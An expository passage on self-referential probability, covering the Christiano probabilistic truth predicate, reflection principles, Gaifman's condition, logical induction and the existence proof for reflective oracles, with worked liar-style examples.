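If *P*(φ) is 1, then Pr(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2 also has probability 1, and so does the biconditional φ ↔ Pr(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2. The biconditional also has probability 1 if *P*(φ) is 0, since both sides then have probability 0. If *P*(φ) is 0.7, the right-hand side has probability 1 and the biconditional only 0.7. If φ is the liar sentence, which is equivalent to the negation of the right-hand side, the biconditional is a contradiction and has probability 0, while φ itself has probability 1/2. So Pr works as a truth predicate for every sentence to which *P* gives probability 0 or 1. For other sentences it gives a probability,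 which usually falls short of what Tarski's schema requires but is more informative than the label "undefined".

A rival approach keeps the schema exact and changes the logic. *Infinitesimally False* explains that in continuum-valued Łukasiewicz logic, sentences have truth values from 0 to 1, and True(⌜φ⌝) always has the same value as φ. The liar gets 1/2. But the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts, so "the liar is true or it is not" can also get 1/2, whereas a coherent distribution gives it probability 1. The approach works for any finite collection of sentences, but Greg Restall showed in 1994 that it fails when the language includes arithmetic and quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"). The 2013 theorem covers the full language with quantifiers and keeps classical logic, but its schema is not exact.

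How much truth Pr captures depends on *T*. The existence proof does not require that a computer could list *T*, so we can let *T* consist of all the true sentences of arithmetic. Then *P* gives every true arithmetical sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0, and Pr(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2 is a truth predicate for arithmetic. The same language also contains liar sentences, and *P* assigns probabilities to them too.

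An ordinary list of axioms gives no such guarantee. If *T* is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "*T* is inconsistent". The existence proof also applies to this larger theory, so there is a coherent distribution that describes its own probabilities to any finite precision and gives probability 1 to a false statement of arithmetic.

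Christiano said in the discussion of the draft that he and his co-authors were defining truth, not belief. Campbell-Moore interprets their theorem more modestly, as showing that the laws of probability are consistent with an approximate form of introspection, in which an agent knows its degrees of belief only to within open intervals. Her interpretation fits the theorem for any consistent *T*, whereas Christiano's fits only if *T* already settles the truths in question.

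## What the probability predicate cannot say about itself

The inner reflection principle states the outer one as a single sentence of *L*′:

> For every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < *b*, then Pr(⌜*a* < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < *b*⌝) = 1.

If *P* obeys the outer principle, it gives probability 0 to the claim that this principle holds and Pr is coherent, even though the principle is true of *P*.

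### Why the principle has probability 0

Let *I* be the inner reflection principle, and let *C* be the sentence that Pr is coherent over *T*, meaning that Pr obeys the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to everything *T* proves. If a coherent *P* satisfies outer reflection, then *P*(*C* and *I*) = 0. The proof uses the sentence *K* from the discussion of strict inequalities, for which *T* proves *K* ↔ Pr(⌜*K*⌝) < 1.

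1. As we saw, *P* gives probability 1 to *K*, and so to Pr(⌜*K*⌝) < 1. That inequality is therefore true in almost every model in the lottery, that is, in all of them except a set with total probability 0.
2. Take a model in which Pr(⌜*K*⌝) < 1, and suppose that *C* and *I* are both true in it. By *C*, Pr(⌜*K*⌝) is at least 0, so it lies between −1 and 1. By *I*, the model then gives the value 1 to Pr(⌜−1 < Pr(⌜*K*⌝) < 1⌝).
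3. *T* proves that −1 < Pr(⌜*K*⌝) < 1 implies *K*. By *C*, the probability of *K* is at least that of any sentence that implies it, so Pr(⌜*K*⌝) = 1 in the model. This contradicts the choice of the model.

So *C* and *I* are never both true in these models, and their conjunction has probability 0. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano had similarly written that the universally quantified principle is true but has probability 0.

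Without outer reflection, *C* and *I* can both have probability 1. Let *P*₀ be a distribution that obeys outer reflection over Peano arithmetic, and let *P* give probability 1 to every sentence true in the structure formed by the ordinary whole numbers with Pr interpreted as *P*₀. *C* and *I* are true of *P*₀, so *P* gives them probability 1. This isn't useful, because Pr describes *P*₀ instead of *P*, and the two differ on *K*. *P*₀(*K*) is 1, so the sentence Pr(⌜*K*⌝) < 1 is false in the structure and *P*(*K*) is 0.

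A reasoner cannot condition on *P*'s own reflection principle, because conditioning on a sentence means dividing by its probability, and *P* gives the principle probability 0. The hope had been that *P* would give it at least a small positive probability, so that a reasoner could condition on it, obtain a distribution with more knowledge of itself, and repeat the process.

### Allowing a margin for error

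The contradiction depends on the difference between 1 and a value infinitesimally below 1, so a small margin ε might remove it. Consider this weaker rule for a particular φ, *a* and *b*:

> If *a* < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < *b*, then Pr(⌜*a* − ε < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < *b* + ε⌝) > 1 − ε.

*P* assigns probability 1 to every such instance. If it assigned less to one of them, there would be a positive probability that *a* < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < *b* while the conclusion is false. Since *a* < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < *b* would then have positive probability, the converse form of outer reflection implies that *a* ≤ *P*(φ) ≤ *b*. So *P*(φ) lies strictly between *a* − ε and *b* + ε, and by outer reflection *P* assigns probability 1 to the sentence saying that Pr(⌜φ⌝) does too. Outer reflection applied to that sentence shows that *P* also assigns probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability exceeds 1 − ε. This claim is the conclusion of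 the rule, so it cannot be false with positive probability.

This still takes a separate argument for each instance. To use the rule in general, a reasoner needs a single sentence that quantifies over all φ, *a* and *b*. In the discussion of the impossibility result, one participant recalled that Christiano had a proof that no such sentence can have probability 1 when ε is small enough. Someone replied with a sketch of the idea but asked others to check it, since the argument might rule out only a slightly stronger principle.

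The proposed obstacle is an infinite system of liar-like sentences. Suppose the appropriate probability of each sentence is a function of the probabilities of all the others, and every probability must be within a single margin ε of its target. If there are finitely many sentences and the function is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees an exact solution. If there are infinitely many sentences, and distance is measured by the largest disagreement on any sentence, some functions move every assignment of probabilities by at least a fixed distance. This can happen even with Lipschitz functions, in which a change in the input changes the output by at most a constant multiple. If ε is smaller than that fixed distance, no assignment is within ε of its target on every sentence. The existence proof for *P* avoids this problem because convergence in the product topology constrains only finitely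 many sentences at a time.

Another participant suggested letting ε depend on φ. Nobody found a good rule for choosing it.

### Numbers larger than every ordinary number

The sentence *G*, whose probability is 0.3, shows what goes wrong with infinitely many statements. As we saw, in 30% of the models Pr(⌜*G*⌝) is below 0.3 but above 0.3 − 1/*n* for every ordinary positive whole number *n*. Yet *T* proves that any value below 0.3 is at most 0.3 − 1/*n* for some positive whole number *n*. So each of these models contains such an *n*, and it must be larger than every ordinary number.

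Models that contain such numbers are called nonstandard, and they satisfy every axiom of *T*. To show that they exist, we can add a new name *c* to the language and the axioms *c* > 1, *c* > 2, *c* > 3 and so on. Any finite number of these axioms holds in an ordinary model if *c* is large enough, so by the compactness theorem some model of *T* satisfies all of them.

*G* forces only 30% of the lottery over models to be nonstandard, but a reader of Yudkowsky's announcement found a sentence that forces all of it to be. Let *Z* be equivalent to Pr(⌜*Z*⌝) = 0. If *P*(*Z*) were positive, then by outer reflection *P* would assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜*Z*⌝) being above some positive rational, so *Z* would have probability 0, a contradiction. Hence *P*(*Z*) = 0, and *P* assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜*Z*⌝) being nonzero. For each ordinary *n*, it also assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜*Z*⌝) being within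 1/*n* of 0. So in almost every model, Pr(⌜*Z*⌝) is a nonzero infinitesimal.

The same discussion produced an argument that *P* assigns probability 0 to every complete theory, meaning one that settles every sentence. Take any sentence φ with positive probability, and choose a rational *p* between one third and two thirds of *P*(φ). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to "φ, and the probability of (φ and ψ) is below *p*". The reasoning used for *G* shows that "φ and ψ" has probability exactly *p*. So ψ divides φ into two parts, each with less than two thirds of φ's probability. We can divide each part again in the same way, as often as we like. A complete theory lies in only one part at each stage, so its probability is 0.

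One commenter suggested a way to interpret the real world as a nonstandard model. An agent computes an endless sequence of approximations to *P*, and Pr is the approximation at an infinitely late stage. Its value for φ would then be infinitely close to *P*(φ) but not necessarily equal to it. The commenter called this picture handwavy, since choosing the late stage requires an ultrafilter, a non-constructive object that nobody could compute. The picture still makes the 30% easier to understand, because approximations to the probability of *G* could converge to 0.3 while falling sometimes just below it and sometimes just above.

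### Gaifman's condition

Haim Gaifman's 1964 condition on quantifiers excludes this behaviour. It requires that, for every formula ψ(*x*) about whole numbers,

*P*(there is an *x* such that ψ(*x*)) = lim *P*(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(*n*)) as *n* grows.

The condition requires a reasoner who is confident that some number has a property to be fairly confident that one of the first *n* numbers has it, for large enough *n*. For the property "*x* is positive and Pr(⌜*G*⌝) ≤ 0.3 − 1/*x*", the probability that some number has it is 0.3, but the probability that one of the first *n* numbers has it is 0 for every *n*. With *Z*, the two probabilities are 1 and 0. Campbell-Moore describes the 2013 construction as badly failing the condition for this reason, and finds the same failure in an earlier theory of self-referential probability by Hannes Leitgeb.

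Because of this failure, an agent that reasons about an unlimited future can be certain that an event will happen on some day and also certain, of each particular day, that it will not happen then. According to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Christiano's logic fails a test of this kind, in which an agent puts off a task forever while believing it will get done.

Even if *T* contains every truth of ordinary arithmetic, *G* and *Z* still have the probabilities we derived, because the derivations use only coherence, outer reflection and some elementary facts about fractions. So no distribution, however complicated, satisfies both outer reflection and Gaifman's condition.

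For ordinary arithmetic without Pr, a distribution satisfying Gaifman's condition exists, but it is too complicated for arithmetic to define. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) asked whether a system of inductive logic could have both a language rich enough for science and computable probabilities. They proved that if *P* is coherent over Peano arithmetic and satisfies Gaifman's condition, it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

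The proof is by induction on the number of unbounded quantifiers. Peano arithmetic proves or refutes every sentence whose quantifiers are all bounded, so *P* gives the true ones probability 1 and the false ones probability 0. Suppose *P* does the same for every ψ(*n*), and consider the sentence "there is an *x* such that ψ(*x*)". If it is true, some ψ(*n*) is true and has probability 1, so the whole sentence has probability 1. If it is false, every ψ(*n*) has probability 0, and so does every finite disjunction of them. The probability of the whole sentence is the limit of the probabilities of these disjunctions, so it is also 0. The case of "for all" follows by negation. *P* therefore gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, so by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define it.

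Gaifman and Marc Snir had accepted this consequence in 1982, and proposed calling a distribution definable if arithmetic can define its values on empirical sentences without quantifiers. These values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that arithmetic was included in the language to provide usable probabilities for complex hypotheses too, and that this proposal abandons that goal.

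If we drop Gaifman's condition, coherent distributions over Peano arithmetic can be limit-computable. We can build a simple one by going through all the sentences, adding each to the theory unless the theory so far refutes it, and giving probability 1 to every sentence in the resulting theory. Averaging several such distributions gives intermediate probabilities, so a reasoner can learn by conditioning. The self-reflective distribution found in 2015 is also limit-computable, so being able to describe itself does not put it in a higher complexity class.

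No coherent distribution over arithmetic can be computable, for the reason given earlier. Mercier and colleagues also rule out a program that approximates all the probabilities from below, because approximating the probability of a sentence's negation from below also approximates the sentence's own probability from above, and the two approximations together would make *P* computable. In their view, limit-computable probabilities are "as useless as" undefinable ones to finite reasoners, who never learn how far off the current estimate is, or even in which direction. This seems right about what anyone could calculate, but it doesn't count against the 2015 result, which was meant to show that a language can define a distribution that describes itself, not to provide usable probabilities.

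### Exact truth in a many-valued logic

Łukasiewicz's logic, the rival approach that keeps Tarski's schema exact, relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Its negation takes *x* to 1 − *x*, and one of its disjunctions adds the two values, capped at 1. Both operations are continuous, so for a finite collection of quantifier-free sentences that refer to one another's truth, the rules define a continuous function from the cube of possible values to itself. The theorem then gives an assignment that satisfies every rule. For the liar, the assignment must satisfy *x* = 1 − *x*.

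Continuity also limits what the language can express. A connective meaning "is less than fully true" would have to jump from 1 to 0 when its input reached 1, and applying it to a self-referential sentence would bring back the liar paradox. The 2013 language can express such sharp thresholds, as in *G* and *K*.

Quantifiers reintroduce the problem with infinity, because the value of "there is an *n* such that ψ(*n*)" is the least upper bound of the values of its instances, and infinitely many small changes can raise that bound abruptly. Let *R* be equivalent to "for some *n*, the disjunction of *n* copies of '*R* is not true' is true", and let *r* be its value. The disjunction of *n* copies has the value *n*(1 − *r*), up to a maximum of 1. If *r* is less than 1, this value reaches 1 for large enough *n*, so *r* would have to be 1. If *r* is 1, every disjunction has the value 0, so *r* would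 have to be 0. *R* therefore has no consistent value over the ordinary whole numbers.

Restall found this kind of failure. Petr Hájek, Jeff Paris and John Shepherdson later showed that arithmetic with the exact schema is consistent in this logic but has only nonstandard models. In such a model, *R* can be fully true because some nonstandard number *n* satisfies the description, while each ordinary *n* gives a disjunction with the value 0.

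### Ranges of probability

Campbell-Moore avoids the nonstandard numbers by giving up precise values for some sentences. Her semantics extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which starts with no verdicts about which sentences are true and adds them in stages. "Snow is white" gets a verdict first, then "'Snow is white' is true", and so on, but the liar sentence never gets one. The process never withdraws a verdict, so it eventually reaches a stage where evaluating every sentence again adds nothing. That stage is also a fixed point, but reaching it doesn't require Kakutani's or Brouwer's theorem.

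To include probability, she starts from a collection of possible worlds, each with a probability measure that represents the agent's beliefs there. At a given world, the probability of φ is at least 0.7 once that world's measure gives a total of at least 0.7 to the worlds where φ already has the verdict "true". A sentence that is true only if its own probability is below 1/2 never gets a verdict in any world, so we can say only that its probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

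In return, the probabilities satisfy a suitable form of Gaifman's condition if the underlying measures are countably additive, meaning that probabilities add up over an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events as they do over finitely many. Arithmetic then still describes the ordinary natural numbers. Introspection also becomes consistent if we state it with a truth predicate: if it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least *a*, then the agent is certain that it is. When the statement about φ's probability is neither true nor false, the principle implies nothing.

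The drawback is greatest for the sentences that motivated the subject. If Alice's promotion depends on her own degree of belief that it will happen, a range from 0 to 1 does little to help her decide what to do, whereas the 2013 theorem gives her a number. I would not call either answer wrong, because they answer somewhat different questions: which probabilities the facts determine, and which an agent could stably have.

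### Axioms that a reasoner can state about its own probabilities

Another approach is to state the laws of self-applied probability as axioms and see which principles of self-knowledge can be added to them. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) does this in a language with classical logic and exact values. "Typefree" means that the probability predicate applies to sentences that contain it. The basic system has the usual laws for finitely many sentences and a rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1. The paper rejects the rule that whatever has probability 1 is true, because together the two rules lead to a form of the liar paradox.

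Even this modest system becomes inconsistent if we add the introspection axiom that Pr(⌜Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 1⌝) = 1 whenever Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 1. Let λ be equivalent to "Pr(⌜λ⌝) is not 1". If Pr(⌜λ⌝) were 1, the new axiom would give probability 1 to Pr(⌜λ⌝) = 1, and therefore to the negation of λ. But λ and its negation can't both have probability 1, so the system proves that Pr(⌜λ⌝) is not 1. This is equivalent to λ, so the system also proves λ, and therefore that Pr(⌜λ⌝) = 1, which is a contradiction.

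The last step works only because the new principle is an axiom, so its consequences get probability 1. Cieśliński and colleagues note that their proof does not rule out a model in which the principle is simply true. Similarly, the inner reflection principle is true of *P*, but *P* cannot give positive probability to that principle together with *P*'s own coherence.

Their system is consistent with the converse axiom, which says that if it is certain that φ has probability 1, then φ has probability 1. Every distribution that obeys outer reflection also has this property. The system cannot consistently include the corresponding principle for probabilities below 1, in either direction. It also cannot prove the general statement that everything it proves has probability 1, although it has a rule to that effect. A second system adds Gaifman's condition as an axiom, over a background theory of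 the real numbers.

### Logical induction, a computable alternative

All the distributions so far give probability 1 to every theorem, so no program can compute them. A computable distribution must make mistakes about logic, and *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that in any such distribution, the logically consistent outcomes have total probability 0. A computable reasoner can still improve over time. It should learn logical relations between sentences before it can prove the sentences themselves, and it should give about 10% to a claim that a distant digit of π is a 7. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that MIRI researchers first found separate ways to achieve two such goals and had difficulty combining them.

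Logical induction, which a MIRI group led by Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2016, achieves both. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true, and its price on day *n* is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A slow but reliable process lists the theorems of *T*. A trader is an efficient program that computes how many shares to buy or sell each day as a continuous function of that day's prices. It exploits the market if, across the outcomes still allowed by the theorems listed so far, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

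A program can find suitable prices as follows:

1. Each day, combine a growing list of traders into one large trader, with a budget for each that limits its losses. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.
2. Consider the function that raises the price of each share the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each share it wants to sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Only finitely many sentences are involved on any one day, and the function is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives prices that it leaves unchanged.
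3. At these prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing. It cannot profit from either.
4. Search through rational prices until some come close enough to this fixed point. The allowed error shrinks fast enough from day to day that the trader's total gain stays bounded.

The existence proof for *P* assumes perfect knowledge of logic and establishes a single fixed point for all sentences. The program instead finds an approximate fixed point each day for finitely many sentences, so the whole process is computable, though far too slow for practical use.

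To see how a logical inductor treats a liar sentence, let *L*ₙ be equivalent to "the price of *L*ₙ on day *n* is below 0.3" for each day *n*. If the price were below 0.29 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on each of those days for less than 29 cents. The sentences would be true, so each share would pay a dollar, and the trader's profits would grow without limit. If the price were above 0.31 infinitely often, selling would be just as profitable. The same argument works for any margin, however small, so the day-*n* price of *L*ₙ converges to 0.3.

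Each *L*ₙ is still true or false, because the price on day *n* is a definite number that anyone can eventually compute. Later prices for that sentence therefore go to 1 or 0. On day *n*, an efficient trader cannot exploit the tiny difference between the price and 0.3. The 30% is now ordinary uncertainty about the result of a long calculation, and needs no infinitesimals.

A logical inductor also learns about its own current prices in general. Suppose an efficient program lists a sentence and an interval for each day. If the day's price for the sentence lies inside the interval by more than a margin that shrinks to 0, the inductor gives a probability close to 1 to the statement that the price lies in the interval. If the price lies outside by more than that margin, the probability is close to 0. In both cases the error goes to 0 as the days pass, but on any particular day the prices may be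 incoherent and the inductor may be quite wrong about them.

The price of each sentence converges, but the prices are coherent only in the limit, where they form a limit-computable distribution. By Mercier and colleagues' theorem, this distribution must violate Gaifman's condition. The sentence that *T* is consistent is an example. If *T* is sound, each statement that a particular number does not encode a proof of a contradiction gets a limiting price of 1. But a logical inductor never gives a limiting price of 1 to a sentence that *T* cannot prove, so the limiting price of the consistency sentence is below 1.

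The limiting prices do not obey outer reflection either. Let φ be the sentence that *T* is inconsistent, for a sound *T* strong enough to carry out the theory of logical induction. *T* does not prove φ, so φ's limiting price is below some rational *b* less than 1. Outer reflection would require the statement that φ's limiting price is below *b* to have a limiting price of 1, which is possible only if *T* proves the statement. Suppose it did, and let *U* be *T* with the extra axiom that *T* is consistent. *U* can prove that every theorem of *T* has a limiting price of 1, so *U* would also prove that φ is not a theorem of *T*. But this is equivalent to the consistency of *U*, and Gödel's second theorem implies that *U* cannot prove its own consistency. A logical inductor becomes accurate about the prices it has computed, but in the limit it remains uncertain about its limiting prices.

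## Reflective oracles: definition, existence proof and examples

A program can be as self-referential as a sentence if it queries its own output and then uses the answer to determine what it outputs. Programs are easier to handle in one respect, because a program with a given source of randomness outputs 1 with a definite, real-valued probability, whereas the distribution *P* needed models containing infinitesimals to give *G* the probability 0.3. However, a program may run forever without outputting anything, which is a difficulty that sentences don't have.

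Fallenstein and colleagues replaced the symbol Pr with an oracle that programs can query while they run. Its definition resembles the outer reflection principle: the oracle must give a definite answer when a probability is above or below a threshold, but may give either answer when the probability equals the threshold.

### Machines, queries and two conditions

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, that can also flip a coin with any chosen rational probability of heads and call an oracle *O*. To call the oracle, it submits the code of a probabilistic oracle machine *M* and a rational number *p* from 0 to 1. The oracle returns 0 or 1, possibly at random. Roughly, 1 means that *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p* when run with this same oracle, and 0 means that it does not. *M* needs no separate input, because its code can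 include one.

The pair (*M*, *p*) is a query if *M*, run with *O*, halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query:

> If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 1 with probability 1.
>
> If *M* outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 0 with probability 1.

If *M* outputs 1 with probability exactly *p*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may return 1 with any probability. An answer of 1 therefore means that *M* outputs 1 with probability at least *p*, and an answer of 0 means that this probability is at most *p*, so both answers are correct when it equals *p*.

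The analogue of the liar sentence is a machine *M* that queries the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues use the threshold 0.5, but 0.3 is more informative because the oracle's probability of answering 1 then differs from *M*'s probability of outputting 1. Let *M* output 1 − *O*(*M*, 0.3), and let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. *M* then outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

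- If 1 − *x* is greater than 0.3, the oracle must always answer 1. Then *x* is 1 and 1 − *x* is 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − *x* is less than 0.3, the oracle must always answer 0. Then *x* is 0 and 1 − *x* is 1, again a contradiction.

So *M* outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and every reflective oracle returns 1 on this query with probability 0.7. We found the same probabilities for *G* (0.3) and for the sentence that Pr(⌜*G*⌝) is at least 0.3 (0.7). For the oracle, the 0.7 is just the long-run frequency with which it returns 1.

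The truth-teller, a machine that outputs *O*(*M*, 0.5), can output 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the oracle.

### Why each call is a separate draw

If a machine calls the oracle twice on the same pair, the two answers are random and independent. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, a machine that outputs 1 exactly when the two answers differ will output 1 with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). If the oracle instead repeated its first answer, the two answers would never differ.

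Independence keeps the oracle simple to describe, since one number for each pair (*M*, *p*) fully determines its behaviour. It also prevents one machine from learning another's random choice by repeating its oracle call. In Matching Pennies, suppose the player who wants a match chooses heads or tails by calling the oracle on some pair, and the opponent makes the same call and picks the other side. If both calls returned the same bit, the opponent would always win, however unpredictable the bit was. Because the calls are independent, the opponent's result is evidence of how the first player tends to choose, but doesn't reveal the actual choice. If the first player chooses each side half the time, the extra call gives the opponent no advantage.

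### Machines that may never halt

The definition of a query requires *M* to halt with probability 1, and no general method can check this. But without this requirement, no oracle could satisfy both conditions for every machine. For example, let *W* be the machine that keeps calling *O*(*W*, 1/2) until it gets the answer 0, and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability less than 1, *W* eventually gets a 0 and outputs 1 with probability 1, so the first condition requires the oracle to answer 1 every time. But if the oracle does answer 1 every time, *W* runs forever and outputs 1 with probability 0, so the second condition requires the oracle to answer 0 every time.

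The solution is to restate the second condition in terms of the output 0:

> If *M* outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 0 with probability 1.

For a machine that always outputs 0 or 1, this condition is the same as before. For *W*, it permits the oracle to answer 1 every time, because *W* never outputs 0. *W* then runs forever, and the oracle answers as if *W* output 1.

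If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer 1 for every *p* below 0.4 and 0 for every *p* above 0.7. For *p* from 0.4 to 0.7, neither condition applies, so the oracle is free to give either answer. The same is true if, instead of running forever, the machine halts with an output other than 0 or 1, which counts as giving no answer.

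The literature contains two versions of the definition, which differ in the answers they allow in this gap. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, permit any answers there, random or not. Such an oracle could answer 0 at *p* = 0.5 and 1 at *p* = 0.6, although no single probability fits both answers. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, require a single cutoff *q*, which here lies somewhere from 0.4 to 0.7. The oracle answers 1 for every *p* below *q* and 0 for every *p* above it, and may randomize only at *q* itself. They call this a step reflective oracle and regard it as the original definition. Fallenstein and colleagues' two conditions for such machines also allow oracles of the looser version, but the oracle constructed in their proof always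 has a single cutoff.

A cutoff *q* turns the machine's incomplete output probabilities into a proper distribution, called the machine's completion, with probability *q* for 1 and 1 − *q* for 0. If *q* is 0.5 in the example, 0.1 of the missing 0.3 goes to the output 1 and 0.2 to the output 0. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) describes this as pretending that every machine keeps producing output even if it actually gets stuck. An earlier version of the oracle gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability 1 no matter how the oracle behaves. In the post, a machine can also output a string of bits instead of a single bit.

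In the extreme case, a machine *L* loops forever. Its gap is the whole interval from 0 to 1, so its cutoff can be any number in it and provides no information about what *L* does.

### The existence proof

Like the proof for sentences, this proof uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. We treat the complete state of a running machine, including everything written on its tapes, as a machine itself, so one step of computation turns a machine *M* into another machine *N*. We can then describe a machine's behaviour one step at a time instead of working with whole runs, which may be infinite.

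A point in the space is a pair of functions, query and eval. query(*M*, *p*) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 when a machine calls it on (*M*, *p*). eval(*M*) will be the cutoff for *M*, the probability that its completion outputs 1. There are countably many machines and rational numbers, so each point is a countable list of numbers in [0, 1]. The set of all such lists is nonempty, convex and compact in the product topology.

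The correspondence *f* sends each pair (query, eval) to the set of pairs (query′, eval′) that obey the following rules. The new oracle must answer correctly according to the old eval:

- If eval(*M*) > *p*, then query′(*M*, *p*) = 1.
- If eval(*M*) < *p*, then query′(*M*, *p*) = 0.
- If eval(*M*) = *p*, then query′(*M*, *p*) can be any number from 0 to 1.

The new eval looks one step ahead, and its value depends on what *M* does in that step:

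- **Deterministic step.** If *M* becomes *N*, then eval′(*M*) = eval(*N*).
- **Coin flip.** If *M* becomes *N* with probability *r* and *N*′ with probability 1 − *r*, then eval′(*M*) = *r* · eval(*N*) + (1 − *r*) · eval(*N*′).
- **Halt.** If *M* halts with output 1, then eval′(*M*) = 1. If it halts with output 0, then eval′(*M*) = 0. If it halts with any other output, eval′(*M*) can be any number from 0 to 1.
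- **Oracle call.** Suppose *M* calls the oracle on (*M*′, *p*) and becomes *N* if the answer is 0 and *N*′ if it is 1. Let *q* be query(*M*′, *p*). Then eval′(*M*) = (1 − *q*) · eval(*N*) + *q* · eval(*N*′).

A fixed point is a pair that these rules can leave unchanged. For the liar machine, the rule for oracle calls gives eval(*M*) = 1 − query(*M*, 0.3), because the machine halts with 1 after the answer 0 and with 0 after the answer 1. The fixed point has query(*M*, 0.3) = 0.7 and eval(*M*) = 0.3. Applying the rules repeatedly may not lead to it. If we start with the values (1, 0) for query and eval, they go to (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and back to (1, 0). We need Kakutani's theorem to show that a fixed point exists for all machines at once.

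**The values of *f* are nonempty, closed and convex.** Given the old pair, the rules allow each coordinate of the new pair either a single number or the whole interval [0, 1], independently of the other coordinates. The set of permitted pairs is therefore a product of points and intervals. The proof for sentences needed the compactness theorem of logic at this stage because logical relations between sentences restrict which probabilities can go together, but there are no such relations here.

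**The graph of *f* is closed.** Suppose the pairs (queryₙ, evalₙ) converge to (query, eval), and the pairs (queryₙ′, evalₙ′) converge to (query′, eval′), with each (queryₙ′, evalₙ′) in *f*(queryₙ, evalₙ). We must show that (query′, eval′) is in *f*(query, eval).

Each rule for eval′ either leaves a number free or is an equation that uses only addition and multiplication. Addition and multiplication are continuous, so these equations still hold in the limit. For query′, if eval(*M*) > *p*, then evalₙ(*M*) > *p* for all large enough *n*, because evalₙ(*M*) converges to eval(*M*). For those *n*, queryₙ′(*M*, *p*) = 1, so the limit query′(*M*, *p*) is also 1. The same argument shows that query′(*M*, *p*) = 0 if eval(*M*) < *p*. If eval(*M*) = *p*, any value is permitted.

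In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Wyeth pointed out a small gap in the argument. Checking sequences is enough only if the space is metrizable, meaning that some notion of distance gives the same convergence. A product of countably many intervals is metrizable, so the argument holds.

**A fixed point gives a reflective oracle.** Let *O* be the oracle that answers 1 to (*M*, *p*) with probability query(*M*, *p*). We need to connect eval(*M*), which so far is only a number that obeys the one-step rules, with what *M* actually does. The claim is that for every machine *M* and every number of steps *t*,

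P(*M* outputs 1 within *t* steps) ≤ eval(*M*) ≤ 1 − P(*M* outputs 0 within *t* steps).

The proof is by induction on *t*. For *t* = 0, no machine has output anything, so the claim is that eval(*M*) lies between 0 and 1. We then assume the claim holds for *t* and consider *t* + 1 steps.

1. If *M* begins with a deterministic step to *N*, its chance of outputting 1 within *t* + 1 steps is *N*'s chance of doing so within *t* steps. This is at most eval(*N*), which equals eval(*M*).
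2. If *M* begins with a coin flip, its chance is the weighted average of the chances for *N* and *N*′. The number eval(*M*) is the same weighted average of eval(*N*) and eval(*N*′), so the inequality still holds.
3. An oracle call works like a coin flip whose probability is *q*. This uses the independence of calls. If the oracle remembered earlier answers, the current state of a machine would not determine the probabilities of what happens next.
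4. If *M* halts with output 0 or 1, eval(*M*) is exactly that output. If it halts with anything else, the claim only requires eval(*M*) to be between 0 and 1.

The upper bound follows in the same way. Letting *t* grow without limit gives

P(*M* outputs 1) ≤ eval(*M*) ≤ 1 − P(*M* outputs 0).

If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, then eval(*M*) > *p*, so *O* always answers 1. If *M* outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*, then eval(*M*) < *p*, so *O* always answers 0. *O* therefore satisfies both conditions in the form that covers machines that may not halt, so it is reflective. For a machine that always outputs 0 or 1, the two bounds on eval(*M*) coincide, so eval(*M*) equals the probability that the machine outputs 1.

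### Fixing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for any oracle *O* and any set *R* of queries, there is an oracle *O*′ that satisfies the reflection conditions for every query in *R* and answers every other query with the same probabilities as *O*. The only change to the proof is that, for queries (*M*, *p*) outside *R*, query′(*M*, *p*) is now a constant, the probability with which *O* answers 1. A constant is a single point and equals its own limit, so the rest of the proof still holds. Taking *R* to be the set of all queries gives the original theorem.

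The answers we fix in advance may be wrong. Suppose we fix the answer to the liar machine's query (*M*, 0.3) as 1, and let *R* contain all other queries. *M* then always outputs 0, so this answer is false. The oracle's answers to queries in *R* still match how machines behave given this false answer. For example, *O*′(*M*, 0.2) is correctly 0.

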